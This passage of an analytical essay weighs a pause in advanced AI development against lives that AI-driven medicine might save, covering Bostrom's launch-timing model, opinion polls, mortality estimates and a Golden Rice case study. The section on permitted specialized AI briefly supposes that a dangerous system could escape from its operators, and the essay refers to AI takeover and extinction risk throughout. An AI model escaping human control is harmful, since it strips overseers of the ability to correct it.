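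The girl can also wait for a safer launch, but the man probably can't. If a successful launch would give 1,400 years and the risk falls by 10% a year, then under Bostrom's timing formula the man should accept a launch at 65% risk and the girl should wait until the risk is 13%. Even 13% is too high for her, because the formula spreads her risk of dying evenly over her life. A healthy ten-year-old has about a 0.02% chance of dying in a given year, which is lower than the 0.07% that Bostrom assumes after a successful launch, so she would lose almost nothing by waiting for the next few years.

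The risk a person would accept depends on money as well as age. Bostrom points out that people whose lives are going badly have less to lose and more to gain. In the table, the girl's acceptable risk rises from 25% to 63% if her life would also become twice as good. But a poor family gains only if the benefits reach it. TechRadar reported a 2026 poll in which 64% of Americans doubted that AI would benefit everybody.

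### Should the worst off decide?

Many policy analysts give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom thinks this favors an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have the most to gain and the least time to wait for better odds. He notes that even though poor countries have younger populations, people there have fewer years left on average because their life expectancy is so much lower.

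It is harder to say whether the young or the old are worse off. The old are worse off if we count the years people have left, and the young are if we count the years they have lived, but Bostrom rejects the second measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He sees no reason why the 10-year-old should have a stronger claim just because he has lived for less time.

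Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare the total length of people's lives. He suggests that people of about 80 in rich countries might then count as the worst off, because they will miss decades of medical progress that the young can expect and haven't yet lived as long as centenarians have.

He also considers what he calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. On that view, centuries of extra life would be worth far less, and the young would have much more to lose from a failed launch than the old, since they might never reach 70. Their interests would therefore count for more, and the best launch date would be much later.

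Bostrom rejects the full cup view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. A 90-year-old who became healthy again, along with their friends, would have as much reason to go on living as anyone else. He also cites the hospital patients, who were past 80 and valued their remaining time highly.

He is right about the full cup, but the same patients' answers weaken his claim that the sick have less to lose. Someone who would give up at most a month of a year for excellent health evidently thinks her present life is nearly as good as a healthy one. She may still want a launch because she has little time left, but not because she places little value on her life.

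Giving priority to the worst off may not favor an early launch either. Bostrom identifies the worst off by what would happen without superintelligence. But if a launch killed everyone, children would have had the shortest lives. A ten-year-old would have lived an eighth as long as an 80-year-old, so someone who wanted above all to avoid very short lives would wait.

We also can't infer from people's ages how they would answer. Bostrom writes in a footnote that their answers might not match their interests, because they may disagree about how dangerous AI is, care about future generations, or give the answer they think others will approve of.

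### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. In late September 2026, AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly sampled panel. Of these, 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right.

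Superintelligence is also unpopular. In the same month, the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research and persuasion. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

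The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a prohibition, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Only 5% supported the current fast, unregulated development, while nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development. Sixty-four percent wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, the same share as in the poll that Roussel and colleagues report. Respondents could agree to wait for proof of safety without saying whether they would wait two years or fifty.

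Polls suggest that fewer Americans support a permanent ban on advanced AI than a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances. The AI Policy Institute (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and found that a majority preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either an outright ban or no regulation. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of Americans think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI.

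People may also want things that are hard to combine. Gallup found that at least 79% of Democrats, of Republicans and of independents wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security. But 79% of Americans thought it important for their country to have more advanced AI than other countries.

Surveys in other countries mostly ask about AI in general. YouGov surveyed nine countries and found that people in the English-speaking ones were more negative about AI than people in Western Europe. Across the nine, healthcare was one of the areas where people were most positive about AI's effects. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presents Ipsos surveys from 30 countries. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany, 9 in China and 5 in Great Britain. But someone can want AI to read X-rays and still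 refuse any chance of extinction. YouGov's nine countries are also all rich, and most of the people a launch or a ban would affect live elsewhere.

### What they think they are agreeing to

Consent has to be informed, and many people don't seem to see a choice between safety and cures. Android Central reported on a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults in October 2025. In it, 61% thought AI would probably never surpass human intelligence, and 60% thought it would probably become advanced enough to help solve problems such as curing cancer. At least a fifth must have believed both. Those people expect AI to help with such problems without surpassing human intelligence, so they would see little reason to accept the risks of superintelligence for a cure.

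Beliefs about the danger may not be firm either. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

People's answers about the benefit, a longer life, are just as sensitive to wording. In a YouGov poll, people were mostly happy to live indefinitely when asked early on, but opposed the idea later. The Lifespan Research Institute, which supports research against aging, criticized the poll and blamed a question that confused preventing the diseases of old age with conquering death. If the institute is right, Decker might get a better answer by offering people health instead of immortality.

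None of these results gives the largest chance of extinction that people would accept for a cure, or the longest delay they would accept for safety. Expressing a favorable opinion in a poll also isn't consent, and the 8% who think AI is moving too slowly haven't agreed to wait. But polls can show that a claim about hypothetical consent is wrong. Most of the evidence already contradicts the claim that the American public would happily accept the present pace.

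A better survey would explain the choice before asking about it. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) did part of this by telling respondents that some experts fear highly autonomous AI could become uncontrollable and that others disagree. A fuller version would also describe the diseases that AI might cure and how many people die while waiting for those cures. It could then vary the terms between respondents, such as a 1% or 20% chance of extinction, 20 or 1,400 extra years of life, and a delay of two or 30 years.

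A useful survey would need random samples from poor countries as well as rich ones, and enough seriously ill people to compare with the healthy. Some respondents should hear about the lives lost through a delay and others about the lives saved by a launch, to see whether the wording changes their answers. A smaller group could spend several days questioning experts and arguing with each other, and then answer again.

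If dying patients accepted a 20% risk and healthy parents refused even a 1% risk, neither a launch nor a long ban would have everyone's hypothetical consent. If almost everyone, including the patients, accepted a two-year wait but not a thirty-year one, advocates of a short pause could fairly say that people would agree to it, but Yudkowsky and Soares could not say that about their treaty.

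## How many lives a delay would cost

People need to know roughly how many would die during a delay before they can say how long they would wait for AI's cures. Estimates usually start from the 170,000 people who die each day, or 62 million a year. At that rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay. Barnett's estimate that such a delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths therefore looks too high, even if AI could prevent every death. A more realistic estimate depends on how many of those deaths AI could prevent, how soon, and whether preventing them would require the kind of AI that a halt forbids.

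### Who dies, and of what

The number of people who die each year is well established. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, a page with figures up to 2025, count 63 million deaths in 2025 and expect the number to rise as the world's population ages. The best breakdown by cause is for 2023, when 60 million people died. Our World in Data's *Causes of Death* attributes 32% of those deaths to heart diseases and 18% to cancers. Non-communicable diseases, including these two, account for about 75%, infectious diseases for about 14%, and pregnancy, birth complications and malnutrition for 3.6%.

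*Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators, 2025) reports that the average age at death was 63. It was about 81 for women and 75 for men in high-income countries, but 38 for women and 36 for men in sub-Saharan Africa. Part of the gap exists because Africa has many young people and few old ones.

The collaborators also estimate how many years of life people lost by dying when they did, assuming they would otherwise have faced the lowest death rates found in any country. On this measure, people who died in 2023 lost an average of 30 years. Those who died from infections, childbirth, newborn disorders or malnutrition lost about 54 years each, and those who died from other causes lost about 25. The first group made up 17% of deaths but 31% of the lost years.

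Preventing those deaths would also take the least new science. Tuberculosis killed a million people in 2023, although doctors have been able to cure most cases since the 1950s. HIV killed over 800,000, more than 25 years after drugs made it a manageable disease. Existing treatments could also prevent many deaths from heart disease. The World Health Organization reported in 2025 that 1.4 billion people had high blood pressure and that only about one in five had it under control, although the pills are cheap. According to a Lancet press release carried in Scimex's *New Global Burden of Disease Study*, tackling risks such as high body weight and high blood sugar could prevent nearly half of all death and disability. A better blood-pressure pill invented by an AI would not help patients whose clinics have run out of the existing one.

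New science matters most for older people in rich countries, but curing one disease at a time helps them only modestly. A woman who survives cancer at 82 may have a stroke at 85. Demographers have estimated that eliminating all cancer would raise life expectancy in a rich country by only about three years. To save most of the people who die at 80, AI would have to cure many diseases at once or slow aging itself.

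### What AI has done for patients so far

The best-known drug that AI helped to invent is rentosertib, which treats a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. In a phase 2a trial published in June 2025, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Among the 18 who took 60 milligrams once a day, the amount of air they could breathe out rose by 98 milliliters on average, while in the placebo group it fell by 20. This is encouraging, but the trial was too small and too short to show that the drug helps people live longer.

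So far, AI seems better at designing safe molecules than at predicting which ones will cure people. In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trials of drugs that AI had discovered. In phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 drugs had succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, four of ten had succeeded, about the industry average. Recursion, a company that relies on AI, dropped one of its leading drugs in 2025 after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit.

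The evidence is stronger for tools that help doctors detect disease or danger. In a Taiwanese trial with almost 16,000 hospital patients, an AI read electrocardiograms and alerted doctors to patients who were likely to die. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients whose doctors got the alerts had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. In a Swedish trial with over 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to screen for breast cancer found 29% more cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read. It will take years to establish whether using AI in this screening saves lives.

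General-purpose models have begun to help too. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, studied nearly 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians with a language model checking their work made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment, though their patients didn't report clearly better recoveries. Later that year, Google and Yale announced that a biology model built on a general language model had predicted that the drug silmitasertib would make certain tumors more visible to the immune system. Laboratory tests on cells supported the prediction. Models have become much more capable since then, but their suggestions still have to be tested on patients.

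### Steps that intelligence doesn't remove

In January 2020, Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorized it 11 months later, after the company had tested it on tens of thousands of people. A perfect AI designer could have saved at most two days. Delivery took longer still, and by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any COVID-19 vaccine.

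In the decade before the Covid-19 pandemic, a drug typically took about ten years to get from its first human trial to approval, and only about one in thirteen was approved. Drugs that prevent disease are especially slow to test. To find out whether semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, prevents heart attacks and strokes, researchers followed 17,604 patients for more than three years on average. In that time, 8% of patients on the placebo had a heart attack or stroke or died of heart disease, compared with 6.5% of those on the drug. The researchers had to wait for these events to happen, however intelligent they were. Manufacturing can also cause delays. Semaglutide was officially in short supply in the United States from 2022 until early 2025.

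Amodei thinks AI could overcome much of this. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields would compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He accepts that experiments take time, but thinks a few brilliant discoveries drive most progress and that AI could make many more of them. He also argues that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work. If a new drug cured nine out of ten leukemia patients, doctors would know within months and from far fewer patients. This is a good point about treatments for people who are already sick, but it applies much less to a pill that healthy 50-year-olds take to avoid dementia at 80.

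According to Scimex, the world's age-adjusted death rate fell by 67% between 1950 and 2023, or about 1.5% a year. At that pace, 50 years of progress would cut the death rate by a little over half, and 100 years would cut it by nearly four-fifths. So even if Amodei's forecast is right, AI would not prevent every death within a decade.

Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would save many lives quickly. This doesn't flatly contradict Amodei's forecast, because Amodei gives the AI he describes up to a decade, while Bostrom is thinking about the period just before a launch.

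The time that trials and delivery take also affects who dies because of a delay. If cures take ten years to reach patients, a woman who dies in the second year of a five-year halt would have died anyway. The people who die because of the halt are those who would have been saved 10 to 15 years from now. Unless something else makes up the lost time, there are as many of them as there would be if cures reached patients immediately, but most of today's hospital patients are not among them. A halt could also delay cures by less than its full length if governments used it to build factories and networks of trial clinics, so that cures reached people faster once the work resumed.

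### Whether a halt could keep the medicine

The number of lives lost to a halt also depends on which AI work it permits. Guy Raveh, the reader who suggested to Barnett that society could speed up tools like AlphaFold and slow down general models, thinks specialized tools have produced most of AI's scientific advances so far. If he is right, halting only general models would lose few lives, because work on the best medical AI would continue.

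Barnett expects general-purpose agents to improve health far more, because they could also help to manufacture treatments and deliver them to patients.

The evidence so far partly supports each of them. The Taiwanese heart alerts saved lives with a narrow program that reads electrocardiograms and poses no risk of an AI takeover. But the deaths that take away the most years of life often happen because existing treatment doesn't reach patients or is given badly, and a general assistant such as the one in Nairobi may do more to prevent those deaths than more protein structures would. The Nairobi clinics used a model that already existed, and they could keep using it under most proposals for a halt, including the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, so their example supports Barnett's case against a halt less than it might seem to.

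A halt would still block some specialized research. Evo 2, a model trained on the DNA of many species and released by the nonprofit Arc Institute in 2025, took about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, twice what Scher and colleagues' treaty would allow. Biologists could keep using Evo 2 but couldn't train a successor of the same size. AlphaFold 2 took roughly 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, which is below the level at which the treaty would require approval. The Statement on Superintelligence would leave much more room, because it calls for a ban on superintelligence alone. Most of the progress Amodei predicts might be legal under it, depending on whether an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner counts as superintelligence.

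Bostrom also mentions using a powerful system for a specialized purpose, such as research on aging, without fully deploying it. This could give patients some of the benefit during a pause, although a dangerous system might escape from the people using it.

If permitted medicine made enough progress, it would also change how long a halt should last. Bostrom considers a case in which people's chance of dying falls to the low level he expects after a superintelligence is launched, but falls as soon as one is ready to launch. In his model, the best pause then gets longer, but not dramatically, partly because researchers make most of their safety progress early and partly because people discount the future at 3% a year. At a discount rate of 1.5%, some of the best pauses become much longer, especially where the danger starts very high.

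### An estimate for a five-year delay

Suppose that advanced AI would eventually prevent 30% of the deaths that would otherwise happen each year. That is about as much as the death rate, adjusted for age, fell between 2000 and 2023, according to the GBD collaborators, so it amounts to an extra generation of medical progress. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI delivers this, and that tools permitted during a halt would provide half of the gain anyway. A five-year delay then costs:

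62 million × 5 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.50 ≈ 23 million lives

This is 0.28% of the 8.2 billion people now alive. If we count only those people, and count each death equally, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.28 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.7%.

The table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions. The third column gives the share of the gain that people would lose because permitted tools couldn't provide it.

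| Deaths AI could prevent | Chance that it does | Gain lost in a halt | Lives lost in a five-year delay | Equivalent extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 20% | 1.6 million | 0.02 points |
| 30% | 50% | 50% | 23 million | 0.28 points |
| 30% | 50% | 100% | 47 million | 0.57 points |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 62 million | 0.76 points |
| 80% | 90% | 90% | 201 million | 2.4 points |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 310 million | 3.8 points |

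Someone who believes the estimate in the last row should still accept a five-year halt if it cut the risk from 20% to 10%, and on the first row's estimate almost any reduction in risk would be enough. The estimate matters in the rows in between, because a person who thinks a halt would reduce the risk by one percentage point should support it on the fourth row's estimate and oppose it on the fifth's.

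The 50% chance should apply to the risk of extinction as well as to the cures, because AI that turns out too weak to transform medicine is probably also too weak to kill everyone. Someone whose 10% estimate of extinction assumes that developers build superintelligence therefore has to reduce it before comparing it with the deaths from delay. Barnett's point that the dangers and benefits come from the same abilities narrows the gap between optimists and pessimists about AI progress.

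Counting years of life lost instead of deaths also changes the result. By the GBD collaborators' measure, the average person who dies today loses 30 years, while the average person alive, who is in their early thirties, would lose more than 50 if humanity died out. If AI cured diseases but did not slow aging, the break-even reduction in the second row would fall from 0.28 points to below 0.2. If AI abolished aging, people in both groups would lose centuries and the adjustment would nearly disappear.

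### Spending the money on health instead

Some opponents of the AI race think the companies' budgets would save more lives if they went straight to research on aging, which carries almost no risk of extinction. AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while the US National Institute on Aging has recently had about $4.5 billion, much of it for Alzheimer's disease. The researchers behind a proposed trial of metformin, a cheap diabetes drug that might slow aging, spent years looking for the tens of millions of dollars they needed, less than the price of a small data center. The trial went unfunded because no company could make much profit from so old a drug.

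More money would pay for some valuable trials, but forty times the budget probably wouldn't bring forty times the progress. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years. Trained biologists are scarce, and an AI engineer can't become one in a year. Believers in AI can reasonably reply to the proposal that humanity has never been very good at buying medical breakthroughs on demand, and that the field lacks cheap expert labor.

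Under the 23-million estimate, other spending could make up for a halt by preventing about 4.7 million deaths a year, without matching everything AI might do. According to the GBD collaborators, yearly deaths from infections, childbirth, newborn disorders and malnutrition fell by about that much between 2000 and 2023, from 15.1 million to 10.3 million. Much of that decline came from vaccines, bed nets and HIV drugs, without advanced AI. Tuberculosis, HIV, diarrheal diseases, malaria, neglected tropical diseases and infections such as pneumonia still kill 6.3 million people a year. Preventing three-quarters of those deaths would offset the loss from a halt.

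A defender of AI can answer that governments should do this anyway, and that a halt deserves credit only if it frees the money. It probably wouldn't free much. Investors fund AI to make a profit, and if a government closed the laboratories, they would look for other profitable investments rather than pay for clinics in Malawi. A government that wanted to offset the harm from a halt would have to raise taxes to do it.

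### The growth a halt would postpone

Estimates of AI's effect on the economy differ even more than those of its effect on health. In 2023, Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years. The economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that the gain in the United States over the same period would be closer to 1%.

If a five-year delay cost the world 7% of its output each year, the total would be 35% of one year's output, or about $4,900 per person. Economists can compare this loss with a risk of death by looking at what people pay for safety. As a rough rule, people in rich countries will give up about 1% of a year's income to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying. At that rate, 35% of a year's income is worth a reduction in risk of 0.35 percentage points, slightly more than the 0.28 points for lost lives. With Acemoglu's estimate, the lost output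 is worth only 0.05 points.

Both figures overstate the losses from a halt, because they are largely about businesses adopting kinds of AI that already exist. During a halt on training better models, an accountant could keep using her current software and would miss only the improvements.

The loss from a halt would be far greater if AI could replace human workers almost everywhere. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023 and thought this was about as likely as not to make the economy grow by around 30% a year. Five years at that rate would make the world 3.7 times as rich, compared with 1.2 times at an ordinary 3%. The rule about safety spending doesn't hold for changes this large, since people value their first refrigerator much more than their fourth. But that much growth could save lives in families without clean water, if some of it reached them.

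### Which numbers are least certain

The number of deaths is the most precisely known input. The GBD collaborators put the total for 2023 between 59.0 and 61.2 million, and an error within that range hardly affects the result. The other inputs are mostly guesses, and together they change the answer about two-hundredfold between the first and last rows of the table.

The share of the gain that tools permitted under a halt could provide may be the least certain figure, because hardly anyone has tried to measure it. Researchers could estimate it by giving a number of laboratories the same drug discovery problems and randomly assigning half to use only the permitted models and half to use the newest. They could compare the quality of the candidate drugs within a year or two, and their success in phase 2 trials some years later. If the two groups did about equally well, the main medical objection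 to a halt would be much weaker.

To estimate how likely AI is to produce effective drugs, researchers need to know about failures as well as successes. A public register could list every AI-designed drug when it enters its first trial, so that companies couldn't leave out the ones that later failed. Jayatunga and colleagues counted only ten phase 2 results, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 70%.

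The share of deaths that AI could prevent is harder to measure, because nobody can run a trial of a treatment that doesn't exist yet. But more trials could count deaths, as the Taiwanese one did, rather than only errors avoided or tumors found. These trials would be most useful in clinics in poor countries, where patients die young of diseases that doctors already know how to treat.

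## Golden Rice and the charge that its opponents cost lives

Others were accused of killing by delay before AI's critics were. The best-known case concerns Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop meant to save poor children from blindness and death. Two economists estimated how many years of life India had lost because of the delay, and more than a hundred Nobel laureates asked when opposition to the crop would count as a crime against humanity. The dispute has gone on for over twenty years, long enough to compare the accusation with what happened.

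### What the rice is for

Rice plants make beta-carotene, the pigment that colors carrots, in their leaves but not in the grain. The human body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A. In 1999 scientists produced a rice plant with two added genes that restart beta-carotene production in the grain, turning it yellow. Later versions contain up to about twenty times as much beta-carotene as the weakest version.

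Children who get too little vitamin A can go blind, and they are more likely to die of measles or diarrhea. Supporters of Golden Rice usually quote a decades-old estimate that 250,000 to 500,000 children go blind from the deficiency each year and that half of them die within a year. Gretchen Stevens and colleagues published a more careful estimate in 2015. They found that 29% of young children in low- and middle-income countries were deficient in 2013, down from 39% in 1991, and that the deficiency killed about 106,000 in 2013, nearly all in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia.

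### The accusation

In Project Syndicate's *A Golden Rice Opportunity*, the political scientist Bjørn Lomborg wrote that about eight million children had died of vitamin A deficiency during 12 years of delay, and asked whether opponents were partly responsible. His figure averages about 670,000 deaths a year, more than six times what Stevens's team found for 2013. Golden Rice also couldn't have saved all those children, since many lived in parts of Africa where people eat little rice.

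A group of 108 Nobel laureates, about a third of those then living, published an open letter on June 30, 2016, attacking the environmental group Greenpeace, according to *Nobel winners slam Greenpeace on GMO crops* (2016). In the letter, which is on the website of the campaign Support Precision Agriculture, they asked "how many poor people in the world must die" before we call this a "crime against humanity". Greenpeace denied that it was to blame and said Golden Rice had "failed as a solution", according to EcoWatch's *Greenpeace to Nobel Laureates*.

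Campaigning against a crop is not a crime against humanity, which international law defines as an act committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The milder charge, that Greenpeace's opposition caused deaths, is true only if the rice would have reached hungry children sooner without that opposition.

### Where the 1.4 million life-years come from

*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014), the most influential attempt to measure the loss, estimates that India lost about 1.4 million life-years over a decade. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* used this figure to argue that opponents should answer for the damage.

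Wesseler and Zilberman base their calculation on earlier work by Alexander Stein and colleagues. That work found that India loses 2.3 million years of healthy life annually to vitamin A deficiency, through disability as well as death, and that the deficiency kills about 71,600 children a year. In Stein's pessimistic scenario, Golden Rice would save about 204,000 of those years annually, or 9%. Wesseler and Zilberman assume that India could have introduced the rice in 2002, and compare this with a start in 2012. Ten years at 204,000 a year comes to 2.04 million, which falls to 1.4 million after they discount later years by 3% annually.

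A count of life-years lost is different from a count of deaths. If the rice also prevented 9% of the deaths, it would save about 6,400 Indian children a year. Some of the loss also falls after 2012, because the paper assumes farmers adopt the new seed gradually, so a late start means fewer of them grow it for years afterward.

Saving 9% of the lost years is a modest assumption, and in Stein's optimistic scenario the rice is worth almost seven times as much. But Michael Krawinkel questioned the scientific basis of the assumptions behind the scenarios, and Stein, Sachdev and Qaim (2007) replied to him. It is also uncertain how many Indian children extra vitamin A would save. A trial covering about a million children in northern India, published in 2013, found that vitamin A capsules cut deaths by only about 4%, which could be due to chance, whereas earlier trials elsewhere had found a reduction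 of over 20%.

The estimate depends most on the starting date. If breeding problems would have delayed the rice until 2007 anyway, the same method gives a loss of about 660,000 life-years. If they would have delayed it until 2012, opponents caused no loss of life-years in India in that decade.

Wesseler and Zilberman use the paper's more elaborate model to estimate how heavily the Indian government must have weighed the opponents' fears. In the model, officials worry that the rice may do permanent damage. They expect to learn in about ten years whether the damage is real, and think the odds are even. With each year of healthy life valued at $500, approving the rice at once is worth $2.76 billion minus whatever damage they fear. Waiting gives them an even chance of the same benefit later, and that chance is worth about $1.07 billion today. So waiting makes sense only if they put the feared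 damage at $1.7 billion or more, about $199 million a year over a decade. India did wait, so Wesseler and Zilberman conclude that its government gave the fears at least that much weight.

If India had no usable Golden Rice to approve, the length of the delay is not evidence of how officials weighed the risks.

In the model, late objections are so effective because officials who expect an answer in one year instead of ten lose little by waiting. Each dollar of feared damage then cancels $1.94 of benefit instead of $1.63. Wesseler and Zilberman infer that opponents gain by raising new fears just before a decision. They may be right, but a scientist who discovers a real problem at the last minute has the same effect, and officials should want to hear from her.

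### Rice that wasn't ready

*Disembedding grain* (Stone and Glover, 2016) gives evidence that problems with the crop itself delayed Golden Rice. The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines received its first Golden Rice seeds in January 2001. They were a type of rice grown in the United States, so breeders had to cross the new genes into varieties suited to Philippine fields. From 2011 to 2013, the breeders ran field trials of the most promising version. It produced less rice than the same variety without the added genes, and few poor farmers will accept a smaller harvest to improve someone else's diet.

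So when the laureates wrote their letter, Golden Rice was still several years from being ready. *Golden rice*, an article in The Ecologist from about 2015, adds that nobody had yet asked regulators to approve it.

Indian breeders also had trouble. In 2017 Haritha Bollinedi and colleagues reported that crossing one version into Swarna, a popular Indian variety, produced stunted plants with pale leaves and poor yields. The added genes had landed inside a gene the plant needs for normal growth. This matters for the 1.4 million estimate because that estimate is about India.

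In *Golden Rice* (2016), Wesseler and Zilberman had already answered the objection that the rice wasn't ready. They say they took the 2002 date from experienced breeders and genetic engineers, and they blame regulation for the slow breeding. When scientists add genes to a plant, the genes land in a different place each time, and regulators approve each insertion separately. Testing many insertions at once would have been very expensive under those rules, so the developers worked mainly on one at a time.

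This is a good reply, because with lighter rules breeders might have found a healthy plant years earlier. But it shows only that regulation slowed the work, not that the rice was ready in 2002. The experts who expected it by then were forecasting, and developers are often too optimistic about their own inventions. Nobody has worked out how much of the delay came from the rules and how much from problems with the plant, or how much of the regulation was due to Greenpeace.

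Opponents did interfere directly at least once, in August 2013, when protesters tore up a trial plot in the Philippines. Stone thought this made little difference because it was one small plot among many.

### Whether it worked, and what else did

The best evidence that Golden Rice nourishes children came from a trial in China, which Guangwen Tang and colleagues published in 2012. They reported that the rice's beta-carotene was as good a source of vitamin A as pure beta-carotene in oil. About 60 grams of the rice a day would provide 60% of the recommended vitamin A intake for a child aged six to eight.

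The journal retracted the paper in 2015 because the researchers had breached ethical rules. The trial was meant to show that the crop could help poor children, but Chinese officials had found that the researchers fed it to children without telling their parents it was genetically modified, and so without informed consent. Tufts University, where Tang worked, found no fault with the data, so the result may well be right.

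Stone and Glover have a more practical objection. The children in the trial ate balanced meals in which fat supplied 20% of the energy, and the body needs fat to absorb vitamin A. Deficient children usually eat little fat, and many have gut infections that make absorption harder. Beta-carotene also breaks down in air, light and heat, and at the time nobody had measured how much would survive a month or two in a farmer's storeroom. In 2014 IRRI itself said no one had yet shown that eating the rice every day helps deficient people.

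Meanwhile, the Philippines was reducing vitamin A deficiency without Golden Rice. It gave out supplements, taught parents about nutrition and, from 2000, required manufacturers to add vitamin A to common foods. The share of deficient children fell from 40.1% in 2003 to 15.2% in 2008, a far larger improvement than Stein projected from Golden Rice in India in the pessimistic scenario.

Some of the improvement didn't last. Stone and Glover expected the next survey to show a further fall in deficiency, but it found that about 20% of young children were deficient in 2013. Supplements help only while someone keeps delivering them, whereas farmers can save Golden Rice seed and replant it. Wesseler and Zilberman point out that the deficiency remains common in South Asia and Africa, although other remedies have existed for decades. Stein's team estimated that Golden Rice in India would cost between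 $3 and $19 per year of healthy life saved, less than the alternatives. The sensible comparison is therefore between good vitamin programs alone and the same programs with Golden Rice added, and the difference would be greatest in villages that health workers seldom reach.

### Approved, then stopped

Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States eventually judged Golden Rice safe to eat. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to allow farmers to grow it, according to ISAAA's *PhilRice Calls for Reversal of Court Decision on Golden Rice*. ISAAA promotes agricultural biotechnology, but nobody disputes the dates. By then breeders had switched to a version with the genes inserted elsewhere in the genome, which did not reduce yield as the earlier one had.

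Permission didn't guarantee that anyone would eat Golden Rice. *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020), a report from Stone's university, WashU, on his survey of more than 115 Philippine rice farmers, had warned that the crop still needed a company to grow seed for sale and a way to reach poor children.

Greenpeace's Southeast Asian branch, a farmers' network and others petitioned for a writ of kalikasan, a Philippine legal remedy that protects people's right to a healthy environment. On April 17, 2024, the Court of Appeals revoked the permit and ordered PhilRice, the government institute in charge of the crop, to stop propagating it commercially. The court modified its decision in August but kept that order, and PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. The country's science academy, NAST PHL, complained that the ruling needlessly delayed an overdue innovation. In December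 2025 the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case, and the Manila Bulletin (2025) reported a warning from the US Department of Agriculture that the country could lose critical progress on the crop.

Scientists in Bangladesh were running early trials of Golden Rice in 2016. They applied for approval in 2017, and more than six years later the government still hadn't decided, a delay that no laboratory problem explains.

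The accusation against Greenpeace was therefore weak when the laureates made it and has become much stronger since. In 2016 opponents were mostly attacking a crop that didn't yet work on farms. In 2024 they won a ruling that stopped one breeders had finished and regulators had approved, which is closer to intercepting a cure on its way to the hospital. It is still unclear how many children the ruling has harmed, because few farmers were growing the rice and nobody knows how many more would have grown it.

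The court applied the precautionary principle, which permits restrictions before anyone has proved a danger. According to the Inquirer, the court found all three conditions for applying it: uncertainty, possible serious harm and possible irreversible harm. It said that experts had reached no consensus on safety, and that anyone who wants to change the status quo bears the burden of evidence. But withholding the rice seems to meet the same conditions, since nobody is sure how much blindness the rice would prevent, and blindness is serious and irreversible. The principle therefore seems to count equally against planting the rice and against banning it, so it can't settle which to do.

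### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like the Indian estimate, a count of lives lost to an AI pause depends on when the benefit would otherwise have arrived. Breeders hoped for commercial Golden Rice by 2002, but no country allowed farmers to plant it until 2021. A political delay to Golden Rice or to AI's cures does less harm if people can overcome the other obstacles in the meantime.

The two cases differ in a way that favors the accelerationists. Greenpeace's campaign didn't stop IRRI's breeders from working, so much of the political delay overlapped with the technical delay and added little to it. A ban on training better AI models would stop the technical work itself, as if the Philippines had closed the breeding institute in 2001, before anyone could find out which version had poor yields and replace it.

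The Philippine vitamin programs show that other health spending can offset part of the harm from a delay, but the rise in deficiency after 2008 suggests that such programs need to be maintained for as long as a halt lasts.

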